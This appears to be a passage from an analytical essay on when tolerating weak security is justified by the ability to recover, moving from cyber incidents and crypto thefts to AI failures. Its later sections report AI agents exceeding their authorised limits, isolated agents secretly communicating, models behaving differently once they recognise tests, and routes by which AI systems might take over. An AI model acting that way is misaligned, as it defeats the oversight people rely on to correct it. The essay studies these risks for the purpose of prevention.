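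Trout's alternative is compulsory government cover, with a fee due each time a developer trained a very large model, whether or not there had been a near miss. The fee would be based on a survey of experts. To reward honesty, the survey would pay experts more for answers that turned out to be more common than the other experts predicted. The fee would still depend on an estimate of *N*.

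## Testing whether tolerance depends on recovery

Patches, backups, insurance and the courts all leave some losses uncovered, and most victims of a data theft get little or nothing. Yet firms still run software they know is flawed, and economies still grow. Recovery may explain this, but it may also be that few attackers want to do serious damage, or that the damage falls on people who have no say in how much security a firm buys.

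### The case that weak security is good enough

The best-known defence of the status quo is Andrew Odlyzko's essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) quotes at length. For decades, specialists had warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" unless engineers rebuilt computer systems from the ground up. Nobody rebuilt them, and the disaster didn't come. Odlyzko doubts that any cyberattack has hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. Many firms also ignored simple protective tools that had been available for decades, apparently without terrible results. He concludes that the accountants who refused to pay for better security understood the problem better than the engineers did. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019), he adds that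 the accountants seldom explained it well.

Odlyzko expects a digital Pearl Harbor, probably more than one, and thinks society should prepare much as it does for earthquakes. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recommended general resilience, because engineers restore a network in much the same way after a solar storm as after an attack. He wants every organisation to keep backups that are hard to corrupt. Engineers can mathematically verify the small system that runs the backups, though not an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code. His case for tolerating weak security therefore relies heavily on recovery.

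Tolerance also relies on ordinary checks that keep a failure small. *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the example of faxed signatures, which businesses accepted for years even though anyone could forge them. A forged fax could seldom do much harm by itself, because the forger would also have to get past the phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that surround a real deal. Society also slows computers down on purpose. Election officials, for instance, add paper records to electronic voting so that they can audit the result.

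In *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, Logan Zoellner adds cryptocurrency, nuclear weapons and AI assistants that can spend money as harder cases. He predicted that within two years millions of people would be using such assistants, even though nearly trivial prompt injections would still fool them. He suspects that some general law keeps dangerous systems from doing much damage, and he wants to know how far it extends.

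Two of the replies he received attribute tolerance to recovery. One commenter pointed out that banks block and reverse fraudulent payments, and another that people can usually correct a first mistake before it becomes fatal. Zoellner objected that cryptocurrency sent to the wrong address can't be recovered, and that nobody learned to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. A third commenter doubted that there is any general law, since fear of retaliation restrains nuclear states but doesn't explain why online shopping works. That seems right, and if it is, a manager can't infer that her own firm's failures would be survivable from the fact that card fraud is.

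### Why a quiet record proves little

Odlyzko's main evidence is that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. But a few decades without one are evidence against only the most alarming estimates, just as underwriters could learn little about the chance of an AI disaster from a quiet decade. If a digital catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one.

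The record also comes from computers that mostly handled data. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) calls Odlyzko's essay worth reading but repeats his worry from an earlier post, *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, that automation, autonomy and physical power will make computer security a matter of life and death. Unlike a bank payment, a car crash can't be reversed. Schneier's warning is a reason to distrust the old record, but it isn't a forecast, because he doesn't estimate how soon or how often such harm will occur.

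Dan Geer, a security specialist, worries more about failures that spread. In *A Rubicon*, he argues that dependence is transitive, so a shop that has never heard of a software supplier may still depend on it through its bank. These hidden connections produce correlated losses, and people may discover them only when many systems fail at once.

Redundancy is the usual protection against breakdowns, but Geer thinks it can make matters worse when there is an attacker. If two identical servers each break down on 1% of days, independently of each other, both will be down on only 0.01% of days. But an attacker who has found a way into the first server can use it on the second, so the spare barely reduces the risk from an attack and gives the attacker another place to start. Maersk's 150 domain controllers had this kind of redundancy.

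Geer would rather keep alternatives that work differently, such as manual procedures and cash. Maersk's staff kept most of its cargo moving by hand while its computers were down. Such alternatives tend to disappear because they look inefficient when there is no disaster. Geer also warns against relying on ever faster repair. Instant repair would have to happen without human involvement, so nobody could stop a repair that went wrong.

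Odlyzko and Geer both want society to be able to recover, so they agree more than they seem to. Odlyzko looks at how well society has recovered so far, while Geer thinks growing dependence on shared software is weakening that ability.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew the distinction that underlies this disagreement. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, contrasts anticipation, which means preventing a particular harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from harms nobody predicted. Anticipation requires knowing what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful in many emergencies, such as money, knowledge, communications and organisations that can act.

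A food distributor can use a cash reserve after a fire, a strike or a ransomware attack, whereas a filter for one kind of malicious email works only against that kind. Because nobody can list all the flaws in a large program, this flexibility is a good argument for spending part of a security budget on recovery. Wildavsky and Wildavsky go further, arguing that prosperity itself makes people safer. They quote an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks as much as removing every hazard from his workplace would. If that is even roughly right, very expensive prevention can lead to deaths by making people poorer.

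Wildavsky also attacked the demand for "trial without error". Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who applies Wildavsky's ideas to AI, quotes his argument that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can't act at all. They would also be stuck with the dangers they already have.

But learning from errors works only for certain kinds of error. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) explain in *Averting Catastrophe* that it fails because a single trial may expose billions of people, the harm may be irreversible, and the evidence may arrive too late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. The problem is worse when there are many possible dangers, because nobody can monitor them all.

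They set out to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and found that regulators had often assumed the worst, tested for problems in advance and built protections to limit the damage. This matters for Odlyzko's argument because a good record may be the result of anticipation, and would then be no reason to stop anticipating. The record they studied was also incomplete, because one of their five dangers was the greenhouse effect, and in 1988 most of its damage was still to come.

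### Other reasons the damage stays small

The causal claim is that people tolerate weak security because they can recover from the losses. But losses might have stayed small even if recovery had been much worse.

Most attackers want money. Odlyzko said in the same interview that criminals almost always try to steal without destroying the systems they break into, and a ransomware gang needs its victim to stay in business long enough to pay. The two big outbreaks of 2017, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, both spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. WannaCry's makers demanded ransoms and caused serious disruption. NotPetya's makers wanted destruction, and the American government put the damage at about $10 billion. Firms that had left the flaw open for months had avoided such destruction mainly because their attackers hadn't sought it, not because the firms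 had backups.

Thieves also don't have time to use most of what they steal. Suppose a gang has a million stolen identities, and each fraudulent loan takes two hours of work. Ten people working 2,000 hours a year could take out 10,000 loans, so 99% of the victims would be unharmed that year, with or without recovery mechanisms. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued similarly in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attack may work technically but still earn too little per victim to be worth carrying out. This protection would weaken if software could do most of the gang's work.

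A firm may also tolerate a weakness because others bear the loss. One commenter on Schneier's post made this complaint about makers of cheap internet-connected devices, whose buyers can't judge the security and whose hacked products are used against strangers. Customers seldom punish a careless supplier. netwars' *The Sutton effect* cites a report that CrowdStrike had kept almost all its customers four months after its faulty update, though this may only mean that they had few alternatives. Shifting a loss onto others looks the same in a firm's accounts as recovering from it, but the two explanations can be tested. If firms are careless because others bear the losses, making them liable should make them more careful even when recovery is as good as before. The old comparison between American and British banks fits that prediction, though only weakly.

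Finally, defences may be working better than their critics think. In 2019 Ross Anderson and colleagues updated their estimate of the cost of cybercrime and found that society was spending more on defence than it lost to the crimes, according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "cybersecurity"*. A firm that cut its defences because its losses were low might therefore soon see those losses rise. They also found that cybercriminals largely act with impunity, so fear of prison probably explains much less about security online than it does about why weak front-door locks are good enough.

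So recovery can't be the only reason for tolerance. It might still be an important one, and the best way to find out is to look at people who have to manage without recovery.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Cryptocurrency offers the closest thing to an experiment. Its transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Fortune (2016) explains that these transactions are irreversible by design, even when they result from an attack, and that no authority can simply return the money. If tolerance does depend on recovery, we would expect people to guard cryptocurrency more carefully than payment cards, where the bank usually bears the loss.

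The most famous exception is the DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain. It held about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency. In June 2016 somebody used a flaw in its code to drain about 3.6 million, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals by several weeks, so the thief couldn't spend the money. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety.

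Ethereum's developers then proposed a "hard fork", a change to the shared software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no decision was the right one and that the foundation behind Ethereum couldn't decide alone. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported on 20 July that about 12 million ether had been moved and that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that recorded transactions, had adopted the change. Fortune reported that all of this ether came from the hackers' accounts, but Buterin's post lists the volunteers' contract as well as the thief's. Some users refused to switch and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

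Even this ledger could be rewritten, but only because the money stayed in place for a month and the loss was big enough for most of the community to act. Someone who lost $5,000 to a similar flaw would not have had that help.

The theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was far larger. Bybit kept the ether offline in cold storage, and several people had to approve each transfer. Attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea tampered with the software that displayed transactions to the approvers, who signed what looked like a routine transfer. About $1.5 billion in ether left within minutes. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea. The thieves had begun moving the ether immediately, and Ethereum transactions had become so interdependent that reversing the theft would also have reversed many legitimate ones. In April, Bybit's chief executive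 said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen.

Yet Bybit's customers lost nothing, even though the transfer was irreversible, because the exchange was solvent and covered the loss. It borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what was missing within about three days, and it kept paying withdrawals.

Other thefts have ended well through luck that no security manager could have planned on. The hackers who took more than $610 million from Poly Network in August 2021 returned all of it within about two weeks. In 2016 thieves stole 119,756 bitcoins, then worth about $72 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. American police seized most of them in 2022, when the seized coins were worth $3.6 billion.

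### Whether missing recovery led to more care

Large holders of cryptocurrency keep most of their coins offline, require several people to approve a transfer, and store keys on special devices. These precautions would seem excessive for a payment card, which supports the causal claim. But cryptocurrency losses aren't obviously lower than card losses. The *Nilson Report*, a trade publication, put card fraud worldwide at about $34 billion in 2023, or 6.5 cents for every $100 spent. Chainalysis estimated that thieves stole $3.4 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. If all cryptocurrency was worth $3 trillion on average that year, the loss was about 11 cents for every $100 held, or about 6 cents without the Bybit theft.

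These rates aren't really comparable, because one is a share of spending and the other a share of savings. Even with a common measure, higher losses would not prove that people had been less careful. Thieves prefer money that nobody can take back, so removing recovery makes attacks more likely as well as more costly. North Korea, for example, can use stolen ether much more easily than stolen card numbers.

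The comparison has several other confounders. People who buy cryptocurrency may enjoy risk more than the average cardholder does. The industry is young and lightly regulated, and a thief with one stolen key can move a billion dollars, whereas a card has a spending limit. Because a few exchanges hold coins for millions of people, many owners never choose their own precautions. Recovery is also sometimes possible, as it was for Bybit's customers.

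A comparison within the same banks avoids some of these problems. In Britain, customers can dispute a card purchase fairly easily, but an instant bank transfer is hard to get back. Banks add warnings and extra checks to transfers, and since October 2024 they have been allowed to hold a suspicious one for up to 72 hours longer than before. We would expect this extra care if tolerance depends on recovery. But banks also became liable for most tricked customers' losses that month, so liability could explain the extra care just as well.

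The other prediction was that a sector that loses its insurance will spend more on prevention. The nearest case is 2021, when cyber insurance became expensive and scarce. Many firms improved their defences, but insurers were demanding this as a condition of cover. Overall, the evidence modestly supports the idea that people take more care when they can't recover, but not the stronger idea that recovery is what keeps losses low.

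### Irreversible harms that people tolerate

The claim is that tolerating a known weakness is acceptable only because people can recover from the losses. Several organisations have tolerated weaknesses that exposed people to irreversible harm. We can test the claim by asking whether any of them had a good excuse.

Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, had no way to recover from its breach. Anyone on the internet could reach its patient database through an administrator account that had no password. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients in 2018, but they learned of it only in October 2020, when he began posting therapy notes online. After the company refused to pay a ransom, he emailed patients individually and demanded €200, rising to €500 if they delayed. The company went bankrupt a few months later. In 2024 a court sentenced a man to more than six years in prison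 for the crimes, but this could not make the notes private again.

Odlyzko argues that most loss of privacy has little to do with weak security, because companies deliberately collect and share data about their users. That may be true of shopping habits, but Vastaamo's patients had told a therapist things they may have told nobody else. A password would have cost nothing, and patients could not have known it was missing.

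Hackers stole the background checks of 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach the agency disclosed in 2015. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but these people will have the same fingerprints for life, and many had been required to provide them to get a job. The government paid for identity-theft protection and in 2022 settled a lawsuit for $63 million, about $3 for each person affected, although only people with provable losses could claim. Fabius Maximus dismisses the breach as one that everyone had forgotten five years later. That is weak evidence that it did no harm, because a foreign intelligence service that used the fingerprints to identify undercover officers would be unlikely to announce it.

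Hospitals are a harder case. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay (2023), in the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with the records of Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. They compared hospitals before and during an attack, using hospitals that were not attacked to account for other changes over time. They measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, so patients who arrive later may be more or less ill than usual, which would bias the comparison.

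The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital, the share who died there rose by 35% to 41%, from about three in 100 to about four. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate excludes younger patients and anyone harmed by a longer ambulance ride. It could be too high if the attacked hospitals were getting worse for other reasons, but it is the best available evidence that a failure of data security can kill people.

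A hospital still doesn't have to fix every weakness at any price. Suppose 200 such patients are in a hospital with a 2% yearly chance of an attack. At a 38% higher death rate, an attack would cause about 2.3 extra deaths, or 0.046 a year on average. A measure that halves the chance of an attack for $200,000 a year would cost about $8.7 million per death prevented. American regulators often accept costs of that size, so the hospital should probably buy it. If the measure cost $2 million a year, the hospital would do better to hire more nurses. Nor can it avoid the danger by giving up computers, because doctors working from paper make fatal mistakes too.

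The strict version of the justifying claim is therefore wrong. People may reasonably accept a small chance of irreparable harm if they themselves benefit and every alternative is worse, as patients do when they agree to surgery. But anyone who tolerates a weakness that could cause irreparable harm needs a reason of that kind, and Vastaamo couldn't have given one.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Expected losses can hide the difference between harm that a victim recovers from and harm that ends everything. Imagine two firms. The first has a 20% chance each year of losing 5% of its wealth. The second has a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. Both have the same expected yearly loss:

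20% × 5% = 1% × 100% = 1%.

After 50 years, the first firm will typically have suffered ten losses and kept 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its wealth. Fewer than one such firm in 1,000 would suffer as many as 20 losses, and even that would leave it with 36%. The second firm has a chance of surviving intact of

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%,

so in about 39% of fifty-year runs it ends with nothing. On average, each firm keeps about 61% of its wealth, but no actual run of the second firm looks like that average.

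Recovery widens the gap between the two firms. If both also grow by 3% a year, the first will typically end with about 2.6 times its original wealth, because it earns back its losses. The second will end with 4.4 times its original wealth if it survives, but if it loses everything, it has nothing left to grow. A manager who only multiplies the chance of a loss by its size will treat the two firms alike, and so may accept a weakness that has a two-in-five chance of destroying the company over 50 years.

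How much this matters depends on whether firms are ruined separately or all at once. If 1,000 firms each run the second risk independently, about ten fail in a year, and their competitors take over the work. The firms could also insure one another for about 1% of their wealth a year, plus expenses. This kind of ruin can be terrible for the firms and people it strikes, but it is consistent with Odlyzko's observation that the world is doing well. If a single cause would destroy all 1,000 firms, the yearly chance for each is still 1%, but nobody would be left to take over the work or pay the claims, and the whole industry would have a 39% chance of disappearing within 50 years. Geer's cascading failures are closer to this case, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that humanity may get only one attempt at controlling very capable AI concerns its extreme form.

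Assuming a constant risk over 50 years is artificial, since firms improve their defences and attackers improve their methods. Still, if a firm accepts a risk of ruin every year without reassessing it, the cumulative risk can become large even though it looks negligible in any one budget year.

### Four conditions for relying on recovery

The cases suggest four conditions that must hold before a firm can justify a weakness by saying that it will recover.

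Someone must notice the failure in time to repair it, and how much time they have depends on the kind of repair. Bybit noticed too late to stop the transfer but early enough to borrow before its customers' withdrawals emptied it. Vastaamo's patients heard nothing about the breach for almost two years, so they couldn't even prepare their families.

The resources needed for repair must remain available after the failure, including backups, passwords, logs, staff, phones and suppliers. Maersk met this condition only by luck. The condition is most likely to fail when the repair depends on the same software as the system being repaired.

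Someone must be able to pay and have a duty or a strong reason to do so. A bank refunds a cardholder because the law requires it, while Bybit paid because it would otherwise have lost its business. Vastaamo's bankruptcy left patients with a claim against a company that had no money to pay them.

Finally, people must be able to repair the harm or compensate for it. Money fully replaces a financial loss and partly makes up for lost time or a delayed delivery, but it does very little for a patient who has died or whose therapy notes are public.

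| Case | Noticed in time? | Repair machinery survived? | Someone could pay? | Harm repairable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card number | Usually | Yes | Yes, a bank or merchant | Yes |
| Maersk, 2017 | Yes | Barely, through a power cut | Yes, Maersk | Mostly |
| The DAO, 2016 | Yes, thanks to the delay | Yes, once most miners agreed | Yes, from the recovered ether | Yes |
| Bybit, 2025 | Yes, for customers | Yes, its credit and reserves | Yes, Bybit | Yes, for customers |
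| Vastaamo, 2018–2020 | No | No, nothing could restore secrecy | No | No |
| Hospital ransomware | Often | Usually, within weeks | Often | Not the deaths |

Recovery works only if all four conditions hold. If a manager is 90% sure of each and they are independent, she should be only 66% sure that recovery will work. The conditions often aren't independent. For example, an intruder who deletes the logs to avoid notice may delete the backups as well. The chance that all four hold may then be higher than 66%, but if one fails, several others are likely to fail with it.

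A manager can check the first two conditions with drills, and the third by reading the firm's accounts and insurance policies. To check the fourth, she has to ask what the worst-affected person would lose, which may never appear in the accounts. A firm that leaves a flaw open in its warehouse software will probably pass, but good backups and generous insurance won't be enough if the same flaw is in a database of psychiatric records.

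## Judging AI failures that could disable recovery

A manager can apply the same four conditions to an AI system: timely notice, means of repair that still work, someone to pay for the damage, and harm that people can repair. Different AI failures break different conditions, so what she can do depends on the failure. Better monitoring helps when the problem is late notice, but not when the harm can't be undone. The table lists six kinds of failure, roughly from mildest to worst.

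| Failure | Condition likeliest to fail first | How sure that is |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty answer | Someone notices in time | Fairly sure, from known cases |
| A harmful action by an AI agent | Someone notices in time | Fairly sure, from the incidents of 2026 |
| A fault shared by many users of one model | Someone can pay | Moderately sure, by analogy with software outages |
| Stolen weights | The means of repair survive | Almost certain, since nobody can recall a copy |
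| An AI-assisted attack that kills many people | People can repair the harm | Certain for the dead, though experts disagree about how likely such an attack is |
| Loss of control | The means of repair survive | Nearly true by definition, though experts disagree about whether it will happen |

### From a faulty answer to a stolen model

A single faulty answer usually harms one person, and often only slightly. A passenger misled by Air Canada's chatbot could show a tribunal what it had told him, and the airline could easily afford 800 Canadian dollars in compensation. Recovery from such errors is more likely to fail because nobody notices them than because the harm is too large to repair. A patient who takes slightly too much insulin for a month may never connect his dizzy spells with a chatbot's advice, in which case the developer won't hear about them either.

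Late notice does more damage when an agent is involved, because an agent can change thousands of files before anyone reads the first log entry. The Australian government learned of the agent in its Medicare portal 84 days after it got in. As far as anyone has reported, the organisations affected in 2026 kept control of their own machines, so they could still repair them. An agent with an administrator's password could also delete the backups, in which case the second condition would fail too.

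When many firms use one model, the developer can often repair it within a day or so, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. Paying for the damage is harder. The 400 firms in the earlier insurance example could together claim $2 billion for a single faulty update, so insurers cap what they will pay.

A shared model can also disable the checks on it. If a firm uses one copy of a model to approve payments and another to audit them, the auditing copy may well miss the errors that the first one makes. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Even a 1% chance of an event that disables all ten at once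 raises the overall risk to about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if the safeguards were fully independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in what the systems can do, or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so they did not measure how often real safeguards fail together.

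Stolen weights are different because a developer that notices the theft at once and has plenty of money may still be unable to reverse it. The theft itself does little harm. Later harm depends on what the thief can do with the model and how quickly potential victims strengthen their defences, so the work of recovery shifts from the developer to people who may never have used its products.

An AI-assisted biological attack that killed many people might leave the first two conditions mostly intact. Doctors would notice the illnesses, and hospitals, laboratories and governments would still exist to contain the outbreak. The country could recover, as countries have from epidemics, but the people killed could not, and no company could pay compensation for a million deaths. Anyone who calls a failure of this size recoverable should therefore specify who would recover.

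If people lose control of AI systems, they may be unable to repair the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers failures from which people recover after severe losses as well as failures from which they cannot recover.

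The first condition might fail even earlier if people lose control gradually. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, has modelled with the mathematician Alvin Moon how AI could erode people's ability to make their own decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he warns that there may be no clear moment when anyone notices the loss, because each step may feel like a convenience. A hospital might hand its rota, then its purchasing and then its triage to AI systems, and discover that it has lost control only when it tries to take one of these tasks back and nobody on the staff remembers how to do it.

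### An error that leaves nobody to correct it

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument against relying on recovery from the worst failures. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because after the first such disaster nobody would have a chance to apply the lesson. In his view, people would have to anticipate these dangers and pay to prevent them before any had happened.

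Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that early errors with AI would leave no survivors. They make this argument in *Won't we just muddle through, like always?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to every possible cause of extinction, including asteroids. It doesn't show that AI is likely to cause extinction, or that people couldn't learn enough from smaller failures to prevent one that would. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) addresses the second gap. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task.

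His first example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which launched in August 1975 and worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it for repairs, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. The old software let the battery discharge for a fixed time after each charge. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With its antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive an update to correct the mistake. Controllers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

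Viking's battery fault was recoverable until the attempt to repair it cut the radio link, the only means of repair. CrowdStrike's faulty update also prevented many computers from receiving a fix, but technicians could reach those computers and repair them by hand. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never gave Viking's engineers physical access to the lander. It let them work around the distance to Mars only while they had contact.

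His second example shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics very well and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on the ground had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

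### What the essay claims

Yudkowsky claims that people can learn in advance, but that this may not be enough. He thinks NASA would have failed much sooner without its earlier experience.

He argues that it might fall short with AI because people can survive an experiment that goes wrong only if the AI system can't kill everyone, but their methods eventually have to work on one that can. The two systems would differ in many ways, and a capable system might also detect which situation it was in. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. An honest man would return the ten dollars, but so would an intelligent thief who expected to be offered more.

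The argument doesn't require a sudden takeover. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, after studying the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French command expected any advance to take at least three days and probably a week. The French saw the invasion as it happened and fought many separate battles, but they couldn't rebuild their defences in time to use what they were learning.

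Yudkowsky also concludes, in a much stronger claim, that no wise engineer would try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. A task that allows only one attempt might still be easy, so he has to show separately that this one is hard, and he leaves most of that case to his other writings. One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt at its plan in 1940, and succeeded.

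### Whether earlier failures teach enough

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes how likely a failure is from whether people could recover from it. A person who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical attempt, because he couldn't learn from his mistake if the water were poisoned, but he has no reason to worry. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as engineers did when they landed astronauts on the moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. Worrying about AI requires believing both that failure is reasonably likely and that safer cases won't teach people enough to prevent it.

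Carlsmith also asks what would make an attempt critical. His answer is the first moment at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because the systems would fail. After it, they are relying on the systems' motives. He distinguishes four ways in which AI systems might reach this position:

- A single system could take over without help.
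- Several systems could take over by working together.
- Several systems could each grab power within a short period, without any agreement between them, and together overwhelm people's ability to respond.
- The same thing could happen over a longer period if people failed to correct each case before the next one.

Different kinds of AI failure call for different precautions. Carlsmith thinks people can try to prevent a single AI system from overpowering the rest of the world by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. Several systems acting together would be harder to prevent, because the defence against one very capable system may consist largely of other AI systems, which could join it. He suggests keeping AI systems from coordinating with one another. The July attack on Hugging Face is discouraging, since supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. Separate escapes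 at different times are easier to contain than simultaneous ones. If two systems escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before they face the second.

On this account, developers and governments can partly decide whether AI systems ever get into a position that makes an attempt critical, although Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when a system has reached that position.

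Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a different objection in 2022. He complained that Yudkowsky often moves from saying that people must get the first critical attempt right to saying that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments. Christiano expects to learn a great deal from them, much as engineers do in other fields. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argued in response that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to practise.

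Marks gives a fuller version in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each level of capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that this chance depends heavily on what people did with weaker systems. They can study those systems, use them for safety research and strengthen the world's defences. This process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem to AI systems that can manage it properly.

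The arithmetic is simple if we imagine five rounds, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If preparation halves the risk in each round, the chance of survival rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the chance is 0.91⁵, or 62%. Yudkowsky could accept that preparation helps in both cases without changing his conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, makes this point in another comment. He says the dispute is about how far lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones, and that the essay contains no argument that would settle this.

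In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return, but Kraus thinks they don't make clear why. If capability rises smoothly, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer.

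Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, partly answers this in the comments on the essay by pointing out that a system's circumstances can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. Unlike a car on a test track, a capable AI system may be able to tell a test from real responsibility and behave differently in each. Schoen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. The good behaviour they trained carried over to new situations, but partly because the models had become better at recognising tests.

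That is evidence of partial transfer in 2025 models, and it concerns much less serious misbehaviour than a takeover. It is too little to choose between 62% and 77%, let alone settle the size of the starting risk. Greenblatt's description of the dispute therefore seems right, and neither side has yet measured what they disagree about. A developer could collect better evidence by using its current model's record to predict how often the next one will exceed its authorised limits, and writing down the prediction before testing. A run of accurate predictions would suggest that lessons carry over between similar models, while a large error would suggest that they don't. The developer would learn of the problem while it could still recover from such an error.

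Kokotajlo also suggests how to make a critical first attempt less dangerous. Very realistic tests beforehand make it less of a first attempt, and layers of monitoring make it less critical by letting people survive a mistake. He still puts the chance that companies lose control at 80% or 90% if they race one another to superintelligence, because he doubts they would take the time for such precautions.

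### What the 2026 incidents can show

The agent incidents of 2026 are the closest thing so far to the instructive early failures that Christiano and Marks expect. People could still respond to them, so recoverable warnings do occur, though if the first serious failure of an AI agent had been unrecoverable, nobody would be left to report it.

It is much harder to infer that later failures will be recoverable too. If six incidents in a year each had an independent 39% chance of ending without people back in control, there would still be a 5% chance that people regained control in all six. Six recoveries in a row are therefore compatible with a high rate of unrecoverable failures. Using them to judge later failures also requires the generous assumption that future agents will resemble past ones.

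Publicly recorded AI incidents may differ from failures that could disable recovery in the most important respect, which is whether the AI resists a clean-up. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, as METR thought, they had little reason to resist, so the incident didn't test whether people could recover from agents that did. The public record also leaves out any incident that nobody has noticed.

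The evidence since July is mixed on whether people learn from such warnings. Another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions in September despite the company's first pause, but OpenAI's own tests reportedly caught GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its limits before release. The test result may mean that earlier corrections had not carried over to the new model, that testers had learned what to look for, or both.

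### A race between error and correction

Another reader of the essay proposes comparing how fast a situation goes wrong with how fast people can correct it, instead of arguing about what counts as a single attempt. The situation is recoverable if correction is faster. Engineers study this in control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as autopilots on course. Viking 1 was lost because the rate of correction fell to zero. Mars Observer's leak was slow, but no sensor detected it, so nobody began to correct it. The French command misjudged both speeds, expecting the German army to be slower and its own troops to be faster than they were.

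The timing of a response can matter more than its size. Suppose a malfunction affects 10 machines on the first evening and the number doubles each day, while technicians can repair 1,000 machines a day. If they start after five days, 320 machines are affected. That would grow to 640 by the next day, which is fewer than they can repair, so they finish that day. If they start after eight days, 2,560 machines are affected. A day later the number has grown to 5,120, and repairing 1,000 leaves 4,120, more than when they started. The number then keeps rising until there are no more machines for the malfunction to spread to.

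In this example, the malfunction reaches the point of no return, 1,000 machines, after about six and a half days. Doubling the number of technicians would delay this by only one day, so a firm would often do better to spend the money on faster detection.

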